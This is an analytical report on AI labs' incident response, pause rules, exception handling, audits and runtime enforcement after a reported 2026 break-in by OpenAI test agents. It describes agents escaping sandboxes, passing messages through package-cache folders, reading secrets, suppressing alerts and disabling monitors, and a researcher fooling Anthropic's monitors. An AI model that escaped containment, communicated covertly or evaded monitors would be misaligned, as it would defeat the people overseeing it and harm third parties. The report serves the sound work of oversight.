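OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) introduced a stricter procedure. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of output. They pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.

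The most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a major improvement on the June procedure, under which a test apparently continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it.

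OpenAI's rule is somewhat weak because notification within 30 minutes is a goal and responders are only "expected" to pause. SecurityWeek reported that they are "required" to, which would be a proper standard, but OpenAI did not write that. A responder could take "expected" to mean that they may continue if they have a good reason.

In August, OpenAI was still working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page. Until that system works, the model keeps running by default when a page goes unanswered.

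Several other parts were still plans. OpenAI wrote that it would set severity levels for signs of misalignment, name the teams that must take part, and clarify who decides on pauses, containment, notifications to affected parties and restarts. People who are paged may already end an experiment, but that does not settle who may overrule them or let the work resume.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the break-in. For the more capable Astra models, it also covers all other use with tools. ExploitGym would now be covered. But someone has to judge how capable a model is, which may be difficult halfway through training. It would be safer to monitor any new research model until tests show that it is below the threshold.

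### The June alert under the new rule

Suppose the same port sweep had triggered a severe alert at noon on 27 June. The responders would have had until 12:30 to show that it was a false positive. They had good evidence that the activity was real, so on a strict reading they should have paused the test.

They could also have reasoned that the alarm was in a sense false, because the security tool appeared to have detected an attack and they had found a hacking test. OpenAI needs to rule out this reading. Its standard could say, "An alert is a false positive only if the activity did not happen or the approved test plan permits it." A plan for agents that are supposed to work alone would not permit a message board, so the test would have stopped.

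Even then, the rule helps an unsure responder more than one who is confidently wrong. The on-call staff in June seem to have had enough time. They investigated, understood much of what was happening and advised against stopping. A second person from outside the testing and on-call teams should therefore have to agree before work continues after a severe alert. The company could still make the wrong choice, but that choice would be less likely to depend on one team's habits.

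OpenAI should apply the 30-minute rule to any severe signal, whether it comes from a tool or an employee. The company described the rule as part of its new monitoring of models. Those monitors might have raised their own alert in June, but the alert that month came from a network security tool, and the warning in May came from people. It is encouraging that OpenAI's planned escalation protocol covers both automated monitoring and employee detection.

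A pause in June might not have prevented the break-in if the tests had restarted as quickly as they did in July. That month, OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests within two days, and agents got out again almost immediately.

The rule would have made the clearest difference on 19 July. A page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33 unless staff could show that the alert was false. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, more than two hours later.

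### OpenAI's estimate of an earlier warning

OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring will catch the next incident.

One reason is that OpenAI used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If those improvements went into the deployed system, OpenAI tested the system partly on the same case it had used to improve it.

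The company also gave no false-alarm rate with the estimate. A monitor that paged staff about every run would have caught this incident too, but it would have been unusable. A useful evaluation would compare the number of real problems the monitor catches with the number of harmless runs it interrupts at the same setting.

More than a day's notice is not much compared with the warnings OpenAI already had. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the team's observation more than six weeks before it. The estimated page might also have arrived after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, three days before they breached Hugging Face. The page would have helped only if staff had treated it differently from the earlier warnings, and replaying old transcripts cannot test whether they would have.

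A drill would provide better evidence. OpenAI could plant simulated escapes in current test runs without telling the responders, then measure how many lead to a page, how long it takes to pause the run and how many false alerts arrive in the same period. OpenAI has said it is adding automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work. Results from those checks, especially for tricks the monitor's developers had not seen, would be a much better guide to future incidents.

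### Tens of thousands of incidents

Any procedure that depends on human attention has to cope with the number of alerts. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases included sandbox escapes, message boards and attempts to get around monitors.

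That total, in the tens of thousands, includes failed attempts and some cases from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is not a count of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's chief executive called the most severe his company had seen. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had designed those tasks to be solvable only by escaping. Most of the incidents in the total had caused no known harm in the real world. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, and the companies may not count incidents in the same way.

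Large counts are unsurprising because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Suppose a developer carries out 500,000 runs a month, and one in 10,000 contains a serious escape, for a total of 50. A monitor catches 90% of them, or 45, and wrongly raises a severe alert in one in 1,000 of the other runs, or about 500. On-call staff then receive about 545 severe alerts a month, or 18 a day, and 92% of them are false.

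If one person from each of the three teams spends 30 minutes on every alert, the work takes about 820 hours a month, or roughly five full-time jobs. A large AI company can afford that. The greater danger is that responders who see about eleven false alerts for every real one will start to dismiss alerts quickly, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with faulty training environments.

The companies were already struggling to investigate past incidents. OpenAI's chief executive admitted that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

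Staff can reduce the number of alerts by grouping related ones. During the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents in separate runs used the same message board. A single agent leaving a file on a package server might look harmless, but hundreds of agents answering one another look suspicious. IANS recommends combining logs from separate runs for this reason. If the system treats all alerts about one server as a single case, responders have fewer decisions to make and are more likely to see the pattern.

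A company can also exempt behaviour that a test is meant to provoke, but it has to write the exemption before the test and limit it to particular actions and systems. If responders can decide afterwards that hacking is normal in a hacking test, they may repeat June's mistake.

### The cost of stopping by default

Pausing whenever staff are unsure delays work. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI reports that it restarted a large run only on 28 August and continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The monitoring also adds a computing overhead of roughly 20%, though the figure varies widely between workloads.

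A pause can delay safety research. When OpenAI moved paused workloads to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, which implies that some of that research had to wait. For the public release of Astra, the company warned that similar safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running work by agents.

A default pause is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. In the example above, about one severe alert in 12 is real, so pausing on every severe alert is worthwhile if a real escape would do more than about 12 times the cost of a pause in damage, assuming the pause prevents all of it. If a pause costs $5,000 in idle computers and delay, the break-even point is about $60,000 in damage. A break-in at another company could easily cost more than that.

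The result changes if responders can stop a test only by shutting down a whole research cluster. If a pause costs $1 million, an escape would have to cause about $12 million in harm to justify it. The shared credential probably made a targeted response harder in June, because revoking it would have cut off every workload that used it, and log entries did not show which workload was responsible. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or type of test. These tools would make a strict default much cheaper to follow and give responders less reason to hesitate.

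A decision to stop also has no effect if the stop mechanism fails. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in a separate incident, when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. By then, the 30-minute rule had been public for a month. Companies should test the stop mechanism on harmless runs, including at night and with the staff who would have to use it.

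OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again that month. A spokesperson told Mills that it would resume only when the company was "confident" it had more safeguards and alignment improvements in place. That is a reasonable public statement but a poor condition for restarting, because it doesn't specify a test or who decides. A usable condition might read: "Training may resume when the head of security, who does not report to the research team, has confirmed the cause of the escape, seen the stop mechanism work in three unannounced drills, and approved a trial run under live supervision."

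## Exceptions, workarounds and pressure to release

Even a well-written rule for stopping and restarting work will sometimes put a release date at risk. Staff can then request an exception or work around the rule without permission, and either can cause the procedure to fall out of use.

### How a temporary exception becomes permanent

Suppose a standard requires live monitoring of every test of a reduced-safeguard model, but a new kind of test produces output faster than the monitor can process it. The test lead requests an exception, naming the standard, the affected tests, the reason and the risk. As a compensating control, the tests will run only in office hours, while an engineer watches the network traffic. The head of security approves the exception for 30 days to give the developers time to fix the monitor, and records the decision in a register.

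On day 30 the monitor still can't keep up. The head of security can renew the exception or halt tests that a release depends on. Nothing has gone wrong, so renewal looks reasonable. With the exception in place, fixing the monitor is no longer urgent, and by the fourth renewal nobody is working on it. The engineer has also stopped watching closely, and two other teams have copied the arrangement.

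If a company grants *a* exceptions per month and closes a share *c* of the open ones each month, the number open settles at *a/c*. With five new exceptions per month, that is 50 if the company closes 10% and about 17 if it closes 30%. Being strict about renewals can therefore matter as much as being strict about new requests.

Exceptions can also undermine each other. One team may get permission to skip live monitoring because the sandbox is isolated. A month later, another team may get permission to open a connection from the same sandbox because someone monitors the tests. Each exception then relies on a safeguard that the other has removed. An approver who sees one request at a time will miss this, so the register should group exceptions by system.

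An end date works better if a machine enforces it, for example by blocking the launch of any unmonitored test after day 30. Each renewal should require a more senior approver and evidence that the compensating control has operated. After two renewals, the company should have to change the standard or stop the activity.

### Why people stop following a procedure

Employees who work around a policy don't file a request that can be counted, so researchers have mostly studied workarounds by asking employees about them. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not comply with security policies. The employees weighed the costs and benefits of complying, both to themselves and to the organisation. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance declines.

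For example, an engineer might tolerate 30 minutes of security work a day. If existing rules take 25 minutes and a new check adds ten, the engineer will skip something, possibly a check required by an older and more important rule. The theory therefore predicts that adding one rule can reduce compliance with an unrelated one.

Seventeen interviews are too few to measure such a threshold. In *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) analysed 126 employees' reasons for not complying with security policies and found that the main one was a perceived conflict between security and productive work. A survey of 1,256 employees supported this.

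*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) draws on 118 interviews at a multinational company. Employees who cared about security but found the official rule unworkable devised their own substitute, usually without the security team's knowledge. On this account, workarounds should keep some of the rule's protection. This would describe an employee who removes the names from a contract before pasting it into an unapproved chatbot, but not one who pastes in the whole contract.

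For the more recent *Why Employees Violate Cybersecurity Policies* (2022), Posey and Shoss asked more than 330 remote workers to report their stress and compliance each day for two weeks. About two-thirds broke a policy at least once, and violations were more likely on stressful days. Most gave reasons such as finishing a task or helping a colleague, and very few meant harm. The results fit the idea that pressure uses up the budget, but they rely on self-reports and do not test whether one rule displaces another.

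Snook (2000) described a different process, practical drift, in *Friendly Fire*. The book examines how two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook argued that each unit had slowly adapted the written procedures to its own work. The helicopters, for instance, were using an identification code meant for outside the no-fly zone. Such adaptations did little harm until the units had to rely on each other and each assumed that the others still followed the rules. If Snook is right, failures are likely at the boundaries between teams, even when each team's own practice works well.

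In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Vaughan described how engineers repeatedly found damage to seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets before Challenger broke up in 1986. They analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and gradually widened what they considered normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and argued that managers had largely followed their own rules. The presidential commission on the accident found that managers had waived a launch constraint six times in a row before the final flight.

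This is the best explanation of permanent exceptions, because it predicts both complete paperwork and a standard that loosens a little with each success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested part of it in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. Participants rated a manager whose mission had narrowly escaped failure about as highly as one whose mission had succeeded without a close call. Something similar may have happened when the UK AI Security Institute continued to accept open internet access as models improved, and when Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flags on faulty training environments.

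In some organisations, practice never matched the procedure. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them, then keep those rules separate from daily work, a practice known as decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, added a second form, in which staff follow the rules but the rules do little to achieve their purpose. They expected this form to spread as outside scrutiny of compliance increased.

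*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) looked for decoupling in data on over 5,000 US hospitals. Security investment did less to prevent breaches at hospitals classed as "symbolic" adopters. However, the paper inferred this classification from characteristics such as size and ownership, without observing what staff did.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies using only what they had disclosed. Eleven scored zero on their commitment to secure model weights. This is consistent with decoupling, but companies also have good reasons to keep their weight security private.

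| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance budget | A new rule reduces compliance with unrelated rules | Drop rules of little value |
| Shadow security | Workarounds keep some of the protection | Learn from the workaround and make the official way easier |
| Practical drift | Failures occur where teams rely on each other | Test handovers between teams |
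| Normalisation of deviance | Records show approved departures that grow over time | Fix the limit before seeing results |
| Decoupling | Practice never matched the rule, or matches it without achieving the aim | Observe the work and measure its outcome |

Several of these causes can operate at once, but the records help to tell them apart. If staff were already skipping a check in its first month, neither drift nor a series of past successes can explain why.

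### When a deviation keeps a system safe

In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), the safety researcher Hollnagel argues that "work-as-imagined" never fully matches "work-as-done", because the people who write procedures cannot foresee every condition. Systems usually stay safe because people adjust, so he rejects the assumption that the procedure is right and the departure from it is the problem. Investigators who study only accidents will find departures from procedure, but they might find just as many on days when everything went well.

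This is a serious objection to Snook and Vaughan, who each built a theory largely on one disaster, but it is less persuasive as a defence of security shortcuts. People adapt well when they soon see the results, as a nurse may when changing the order of steps in a patient's care. An engineer who skips an isolation check usually sees nothing. If one unchecked test in 1,000 leads to an escape, an engineer who skips 100 checks has about a 90% chance of seeing no escape. The engineer may conclude that the check is useless, even though an attacker or a capable model looks for the gap it was meant to close.

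A company should therefore change the procedure to match a deviation if the deviation still achieves the policy's aim, staff would soon notice a problem, and nobody else relies on the original step. For example, engineers might attach test logs the next morning when the procedure requires them within four hours. If nobody needs the logs overnight, the company should change the deadline.

Suppose engineers reuse yesterday's test environment because building a new one takes 40 minutes. The old one may contain files or passwords that another model left behind, and the engineers would probably not notice. The company should stop this practice and also make new environments faster to build, or engineers under the same pressure will find another shortcut. It will learn about such workarounds much sooner if staff can report their own without punishment.

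### Staff warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI executives reportedly refused employees' requests for more caution because of a release date (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, The Straits Times, 2026; reprinted from The New York Times, 29 September 2026). Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the newest models lacked appropriate monitoring during tests.

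According to the longer extract in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said the company added no security protocols.

In a fuller Chinese version, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company took all security reports and concerns seriously, had internal channels for raising them and had slowed some development. The spokesperson also said the company recognised that it needed to improve faster.

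The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. Their warning closely matches OpenAI's later acknowledgement that its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the tests behind the break-in. However, no public evidence shows that the employees were referring to those tests.

It is also unclear whether an OpenAI standard required such monitoring. If one did, the executives in effect granted an exception, apparently with no compensating control or end date. If not, the emails showed a gap in the standards that the executives left open. Either way, a signed record of the decision would have made someone answerable for the risk, and the staff who investigated the June alert could have consulted that record.

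Outside researchers described similar difficulties in reporting a serious flaw in ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网, their report sat in OpenAI's official reporting programme until one of them contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer. These contacts responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. A researcher without such contacts could not have used this informal route.

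*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites five unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. One complaint was that most of OpenAI's code was in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

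OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme working. It also said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

An outside test supports part of the employees' complaint. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at the security startup Hacktron, starting from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum, reached the shared repository in under 72 hours. They submitted one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. The test therefore shows that outsiders could get in, but not how much sensitive material they would have found.

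OpenAI has since put more people on security. One of Reuters' sources said an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that on 2 November OpenAI announced a security sprint with researchers from Cathedral, the startup that had entered Anthropic's systems.

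These accounts probably overrepresent warnings that management rejected, because employees have little reason to tell a reporter about a concern their manager resolved. They are good evidence that specific warnings failed, but not of what share of warnings OpenAI acts on. OpenAI could help establish that share by publishing how many concerns staff raise, how long each takes to resolve and how many lead to a change.

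### What gives a security team the power to delay

A security team that can block a release has more power than one that can only advise, because an advisory team has to persuade people who may already have promised a release date. OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, after advice from an internal group. A company could keep that arrangement but have its launch system block each release until the head of security approves it. The chief executive could still override a refusal, but only in writing, with reasons sent to the board the same day.

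The team also needs this power before the launch date is fixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI compressed the model's safety testing into one week to meet its leaders' launch date. The company had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. One anonymous source said, "We basically failed at the process."

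According to the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said he had realised the timing would be tight and spoke in April with company leaders, who agreed to a "fallback plan". If the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Such a plan makes it much easier to refuse approval, because refusing no longer means cancelling the launch, but it does not help if one week is too short to find the problem.

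OpenAI showed more restraint in 2026. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September. On 28 September, the company decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

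凤凰网 attributes that decision to concerns raised by researchers, so staff at OpenAI can evidently help stop a release. But they succeeded after a major break-in and a second escape, when the company was under intense public scrutiny. Their success would be much less certain without such incidents or scrutiny. Staff must also feel safe giving a warning, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have discouraged some.

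Competition makes any delay harder to defend. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which every player would be better off if all slowed down, but each does better by carrying on. That comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because a break-in harms the company responsible, so some caution benefits a company even if no competitor follows. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down.

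Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

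Before a training run is a good time to delay, because the company doesn't have to interrupt a run in progress. However, in this case senior management was using its own authority. Nothing in the announcement indicates that Anthropic's security team could have imposed the delay if the chief executive had opposed it.

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay at one company may still have little effect on the wider risk, since it does not stop the others.

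If Anthropic uses the six weeks to close routes by which someone could steal its model weights, the delay will have achieved one of its stated purposes, even if it changes nothing at other companies.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune in September, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. By that measure, a six-week minimum is weaker than a condition for release. Amodei came closer to setting such a condition when he announced that Anthropic will not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters improve. To turn this into a standard, Anthropic would have to specify how much the filters must improve, on which tests, and who outside the product teams confirms the result.

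## Checking and enforcing the chain

If Anthropic wrote such a standard for its misuse filters, someone would still have to check whether the filters met it. An auditor can ask whether the document requiring a control exists, whether the control would achieve its purpose if it worked as described, and whether it did work that way over a period, known as operating effectiveness. A company can answer the first question with a signed file, but it needs records from many separate days to answer the third.

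### What certificates and audit reports cover

Customers often ask AI companies for evidence in the form of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. For the certificate, an outside body audits how an organisation manages AI, including its policy, its risk assessments and its reasons for choosing particular controls. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the results.

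| Evidence | Does the document exist? | Is the control well designed? | Did it operate over a period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes | Partly, because auditors check how the organisation chose its controls | Partly, because auditors sample records, but the certificate lists no test results |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Yes | Yes, on one date | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the systems and months it covers |

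Even a Type 2 report covers only the systems that the company describes in it, usually those behind the service it sells, so research and test environments may be left out. OpenAI said that the July break-in at Hugging Face did not affect OpenAI customers' data or the functionality or availability of its products, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An accountant could therefore have written an accurate and favourable Type 2 report on ChatGPT for the same month.

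### A control that passes two tests and fails the third

Suppose an auditor is checking the earlier rule that a reduced-safeguard model may run only in an environment that has passed an isolation check in the previous 24 hours. The audit covers April to September, when the company ran 400 such tests.

The standard is signed and has a named owner. The design is sound because the improved check tries every route out of the environment, and the launch system blocks a model from loading if the last check is too old. On 1 April the auditor watches the system block a launch. A Type 1 report for that date would be favourable.

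On 1 June the check's script breaks. To keep work moving, an engineer changes the launch system's limit from 24 hours to 30 days. The engineer repairs the script that afternoon but forgets to change the limit back. Most staff still run the check before each test, but busy ones find they can skip it. By the end of September, 120 of the 400 tests have run on an out-of-date check.

An auditor can easily find this by comparing the time of each launch with the time of the last check. A random sample of 25 tests would almost certainly include at least one of the 120 that went wrong. If only eight had gone wrong, a sample of 25 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The company's logs record both the launch and check times, so a script could compare them for all 400 tests instead of a sample.

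Real gaps can last longer than this one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. Depending on the cause, this was a failure of coverage or of operation. Either way, reviewing only the classifier's design would probably not have found it.

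### Rules that software checks before an action

The engineer in the example could change the limit because it was an ordinary setting. With automated enforcement, the company writes the rule itself in machine-readable form and treats any change to it as a change of policy. A program intercepts each action an agent attempts, a policy engine checks it against the rules, and the action runs only if they permit it.

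The engine has to sit outside the model. If a company puts its rules in the model's prompt, the company relies on the model to interpret and obey them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a joint advisory from US and allied cybersecurity agencies also recommends checking the rules at every action instead of only when an agent starts.

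Their June paper argues that existing policy engines are too limited because they can only allow or deny actions. Company rules also create duties and waive them. Deontic logic, the logic of what people may and must do, has a category for each.

| Type of rule | Meaning | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may act | Any agent may read a public document |
| Prohibition | The agent may not act | No agent may delete a user record |
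| Obligation | The agent must do something further | An agent that installs software must notify the chief information security officer |
| Dispensation | A waiver of an obligation | A payments agent need not report a large transaction if the customer is legally exempt |

Joshi and colleagues built a prototype called AgenticRei. It reduces each attempted action to an actor, an operation and a target. Its engine then permits or prohibits the action and attaches any obligation. AgenticRei denies the action if no rule applies, or if the engine crashes or takes too long.

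When two rules conflict, a third rule sets which one takes precedence. In the paper's banking example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment by itself, but approval from the treasury office overrides that prohibition. The prototype logs which rule decided each case, along with a fingerprint of the rules in force at the time. An auditor can therefore check whether someone had loosened a rule before a particular payment.

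Joshi and colleagues cite financial firms that gradually raised the limits on what an agent could do alone, and ended up with a powerful system still governed by the rules for a cautious pilot. This problem is similar to the permanent exceptions described earlier. Making the limit part of the policy addresses it, because raising the limit then requires an approval and leaves a record.

The researchers measured only the engine's speed, not how often it blocks legitimate work or misses a violation. On one computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions would lose at most about ten seconds. The prototype simulates checking whether an approval is genuine, and the researchers had not yet connected the prototype to the software that companies use to run agents. It tracks obligations and raises an alarm when a deadline passes, but it can't make the agent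 fulfil them. In the software example, the installation goes ahead before anyone learns whether the agent has sent the notification.

Such an engine also enforces only what its rules describe. At OpenAI, agents posted on their message board by creating folders in the package server's cache. Wijk and colleagues report that this needed only the permissions for installing packages. An engine with the rule "agents may request packages" could have approved all of the more than 70,000 messages and files. A list of permitted package names would probably have stopped them, but someone would first have had to realise that a package request could carry a message.

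### Enforcement at machine speed

*Governing at Machine Speed*, a September paper (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026), is more ambitious but offers less evidence. It argues that a human cannot read an alert, assess it and cut off access in time when an attacker can move through a network in 27 seconds, a figure taken from a security company's report. It also cites a survey in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day.

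The proposed system has five layers. The first finds AI tools that staff use without approval, and the second scores each interaction for risk. The third is a gateway that permits the interaction, modifies it (for instance by removing personal data), denies it or refers it to a person. The fourth keeps a tamper-evident log, and the fifth uses machine learning to recommend changes to the rules.

Nobody has built a prototype yet, according to the paper, and the decision time of under 100 milliseconds is a target. For the "design-level validation", the two researchers judged how their design would have handled three past incidents. They estimated, for example, that it would have blocked a rogue agent at Meta in "under one second". This is weak evidence, because anyone who already knows about an incident can design a system that handles it on paper.

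Some of the paper's statistics are also unreliable. It gives 47.1% as the share of agents that companies monitor and, later, as the share they do not monitor. It also counts organisations in IBM's 2026 study that were still developing an AI policy as having none. The point about speed is still persuasive, given how much OpenAI's agents did on 19 July before staff stopped them.

Both papers leave the main judgements to people. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose that authorised staff set the policies, thresholds and exceptions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing rules for their engine takes expertise in both governance and logic. They suggest that a language model could draft the rules and a formal check could verify them, but they have not built this. Software also cannot determine whether a rule serves the policy's aim.

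Automation also leaves a queue of decisions for people to make. If a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day and the gateway refers one in 1,000 to a person, staff have 200 requests to review each day and may start approving them without reading them.

### Testing controls continuously

An enforcement engine can fail without anyone noticing, like the launch system in the example. Continuous testing complements the engine by deliberately attempting forbidden actions at short intervals and raising an alarm if one succeeds.

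In the example, a script could try every morning to load a harmless dummy model into an environment last checked two days earlier. The launch system should block the attempt. On 2 June it would have allowed it, and the owner would have known that day. The company ran slightly more than two tests a day, so two or three tests might have gone wrong instead of 120.

Such a script needs an owner outside the team that runs the launch system. It also needs a second alarm for days when it doesn't run, because a broken test reports no failures. It can repeat only the tricks that somebody has thought of, so a company also needs people who look for new ones.

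METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This conclusion holds only while models plan in text that a monitor can read.

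In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable its monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

A company decides what its own tests cover and how much to publish about them, so customers and governments have reason to want an outsider's view. In late July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk and colleagues, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

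The additional visits OpenAI offered made the investigation much better. On the first two, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added a larger set, covering any agent whose transcript matched a simple search for the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board.

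OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the report to seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned. It did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents but leaves all three audit questions about OpenAI's controls unanswered.

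The scope also excluded whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. This omission looks more important because California alleged in November that OpenAI had acknowledged over 80 incidents to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

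They also acknowledge that they could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was far too much text for them to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the break-in. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The need for an invitation may matter more than the money. In a footnote, the investigators write that they were conscious their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had had a legal right of access.

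### METR's reviews at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn shows how much the terms of access can vary, even for the same evaluator.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents' behaviour in the break-in | Risk Report's section on misalignment | Speed of AI research, and the Risk Report's section on it |
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine researchers | The internal Risk Report only | Eleven weeks, internal data, about fifteen interviews |
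| Company's rights | Redact non-public information | Redact anything or veto publication | Redact non-public information |
| Important redactions | None beyond those described | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review was, by its own description, relatively lightweight. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's document. A reviewer with only that document can judge whether the conclusions follow from the stated facts, but not whether those facts are true. Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR expects different terms in future.

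The November work was much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, unpaid. That is roughly 140 person-days, compared with 18 at OpenAI (three people for six days).

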